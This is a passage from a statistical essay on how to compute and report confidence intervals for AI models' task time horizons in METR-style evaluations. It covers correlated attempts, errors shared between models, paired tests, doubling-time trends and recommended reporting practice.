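tasks with one attempt each. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon give a rough value for ρ. If the agent had an even chance on the third of those tasks where its results were mixed, ρ would be about two thirds. METR's six attempts at a task would then be worth 1.4 tasks, and no number of attempts could be worth more than 1.5.

In this example, treating the six attempts as independent would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. One of Barry's alternative fits assumed a correlation of only 0.1 between attempts at the same task. Six attempts at one task would then give as much information as one attempt at each of four tasks, which looks far too optimistic for tasks near the horizon. METR's bootstrap avoids the problem by sampling families and tasks before attempts.

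If the experimenter always takes the model's most probable answer, repeating an answer-only question adds no information. Rewording each question would show how sensitive the model is to phrasing, but the reworded versions would still depend on the same underlying problem. Six times as many unrelated questions would make the interval about 2.4 times narrower.

### Errors that models share

Kwa and colleagues explain that two models can have widely overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better, because the errors in their horizons are highly correlated. Tasks that take people equally long differ a lot in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to include easy ones raises every model's horizon. They also compared each model's success on each task with the rate that its horizon predicts. The differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so models tend to do better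 or worse than predicted on the same tasks.

Suppose a second model solves every question that the model in data set A solves, plus three more at each length. Its horizon is 4.9 minutes, with a delta interval from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, which overlaps the first model's interval of 1.5 to 4.8 minutes. The difference would not be significant if the two models had answered different questions. But they answered the same ones, and the second model solved all six on which their results differ. If the models were equally able, one of them would solve all six only about 3 percent of the time.

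METR ran a paired test like this on five models, which is how it found that GPT-4o scored higher with the old evaluation software. o3 also scored significantly higher with the old software, although its two horizons were 94 and 78 minutes and their intervals overlapped almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more, from 122 to 164 minutes, but METR reported no significant advantage for either version. The size of a change in the horizon can therefore be a poor guide to whether the change is real.

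A paired test shows which model is better, but not how many times longer its horizon is. To estimate that ratio, the experimenter can repeatedly resample the questions, fit a success curve to each model's results on the same resample, and divide one horizon by the other. Much of the error from drawing unusually easy or hard questions then cancels.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's intervals as too large and misleadingly presented, and argues that the evaluation fails to distinguish models whose abilities obviously differ. In the comments, a commenter from METR's side concedes that the intervals are large, but argues that differences between models are generally significant because the uncertainty comes largely from the task suite. The commenter adds that METR probably needs a better way to present this. The commenter is right about the statistics, but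 a reader can't tell from a chart of separate intervals which differences are significant. Publishing intervals for the ratios between models' horizons would show this.

The growth trend benefits in the same way. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240, or roughly 19 percent either way. They were more confident in this rate than in any single horizon. The trend also covers more than 3,000-fold growth in horizons between GPT-2 and o3, so an error of a factor of two is small by comparison.

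Shared errors cancel only if they affect the models equally, which they may not do when the horizons are far apart. With METR's revised task suite, the estimated horizon fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-5, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new figure is barely inside the original interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautions that a shift this large is more surprising than it looks, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap substantially.

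Horizon estimates between 20 seconds and 3 minutes for answer-only models would mostly depend on the same questions, so comparisons between these models should be fairly reliable. A trend would be harder to estimate because that range covers only about three doublings.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval shows how much the estimated horizon could vary if the suite contained a different sample of the same kind of tasks. Barry considers this task sampling the largest source of uncertainty in METR's horizons, and he found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally left the estimates inside the intervals. But the intervals assume that the logistic curve and the human times are correct.

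The choice of curve seems to matter most for horizons of a few minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's bent curve moved some models' estimates outside METR's intervals. Errors in the human times could also matter more in a suite of short questions than they do for METR.

Suppose the bootstrap gives a factor of 2 each way, and the curve and the human times could each add an independent error of a factor of 1.5. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms gives a combined factor of about 2.5. This is only a rough guide, because these errors are partly biases in a predictable direction, and a wider symmetrical interval doesn't show that direction. Reporting the horizon under two or three curves, and again with adjusted human times, would be more informative.

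Resampling within a suite cannot show how the model would do on another kind of problem. For example, GPT-4's horizons on METR's own tasks and on SWE-bench Verified differed by a factor of about seven. An interval estimated from arithmetic questions covers the model's horizon on other arithmetic questions, and its horizon on logic puzzles may be far outside that interval.

### What to report

A reader needs to know how many tasks lie on each side of the horizon, preferably for each doubling of human time, and how many task families they come from. The horizon alone doesn't show this. For example, *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of METR's tasks of 2 to 4 hours, but there were only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. According to the post, these failures pulled the fitted curve below the confidence intervals for the model's success rate on tasks of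 half an hour to two hours.

The counts should also separate tasks with measured human times from tasks with estimated ones. METR does this for its longest tasks. Of the 31 that take 8 hours or more, only 5 have measured times.

A report should give the slope alongside the horizon, with the slope's interval and the base of its logarithm. In a study of other domains, METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25 per doubling of human time, because it judged that human time then predicted success too weakly to give a meaningful horizon. In natural logarithms, the threshold is about 0.36. Data set B's slope of 0.71 is above this threshold, but its interval includes zero. A small suite should therefore be judged by the lower end of the slope's interval as well as by the estimate.

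The report should name the method used to compute the interval and say whether it treats families, questions or attempts as the unit. For a bootstrap, it should also say how many resamples failed to fit, had no crossing or had a reversed slope, and how the analysis counted them. If more than 2.5 percent of resamples had these problems, the rule for counting them can determine whether the interval has a lower limit.

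An adequate statement for data set B would be: "The model solved 8 of 20 four-minute questions and 4 of 20 sixteen-minute questions. We tested no questions shorter than four minutes. The slope was 0.71 (−0.31 to 1.73). Assuming that success does not rise with human time, the 50% horizon is below about 6 minutes by profile likelihood, with no lower limit. In a bootstrap over questions, 11 percent of resamples had a flat or reversed slope, and we counted these as horizons below the tested range." The estimate of 2.3 minutes could follow, with a warning that it is an extrapolation. METR gives a similar warning about long horizons, calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.
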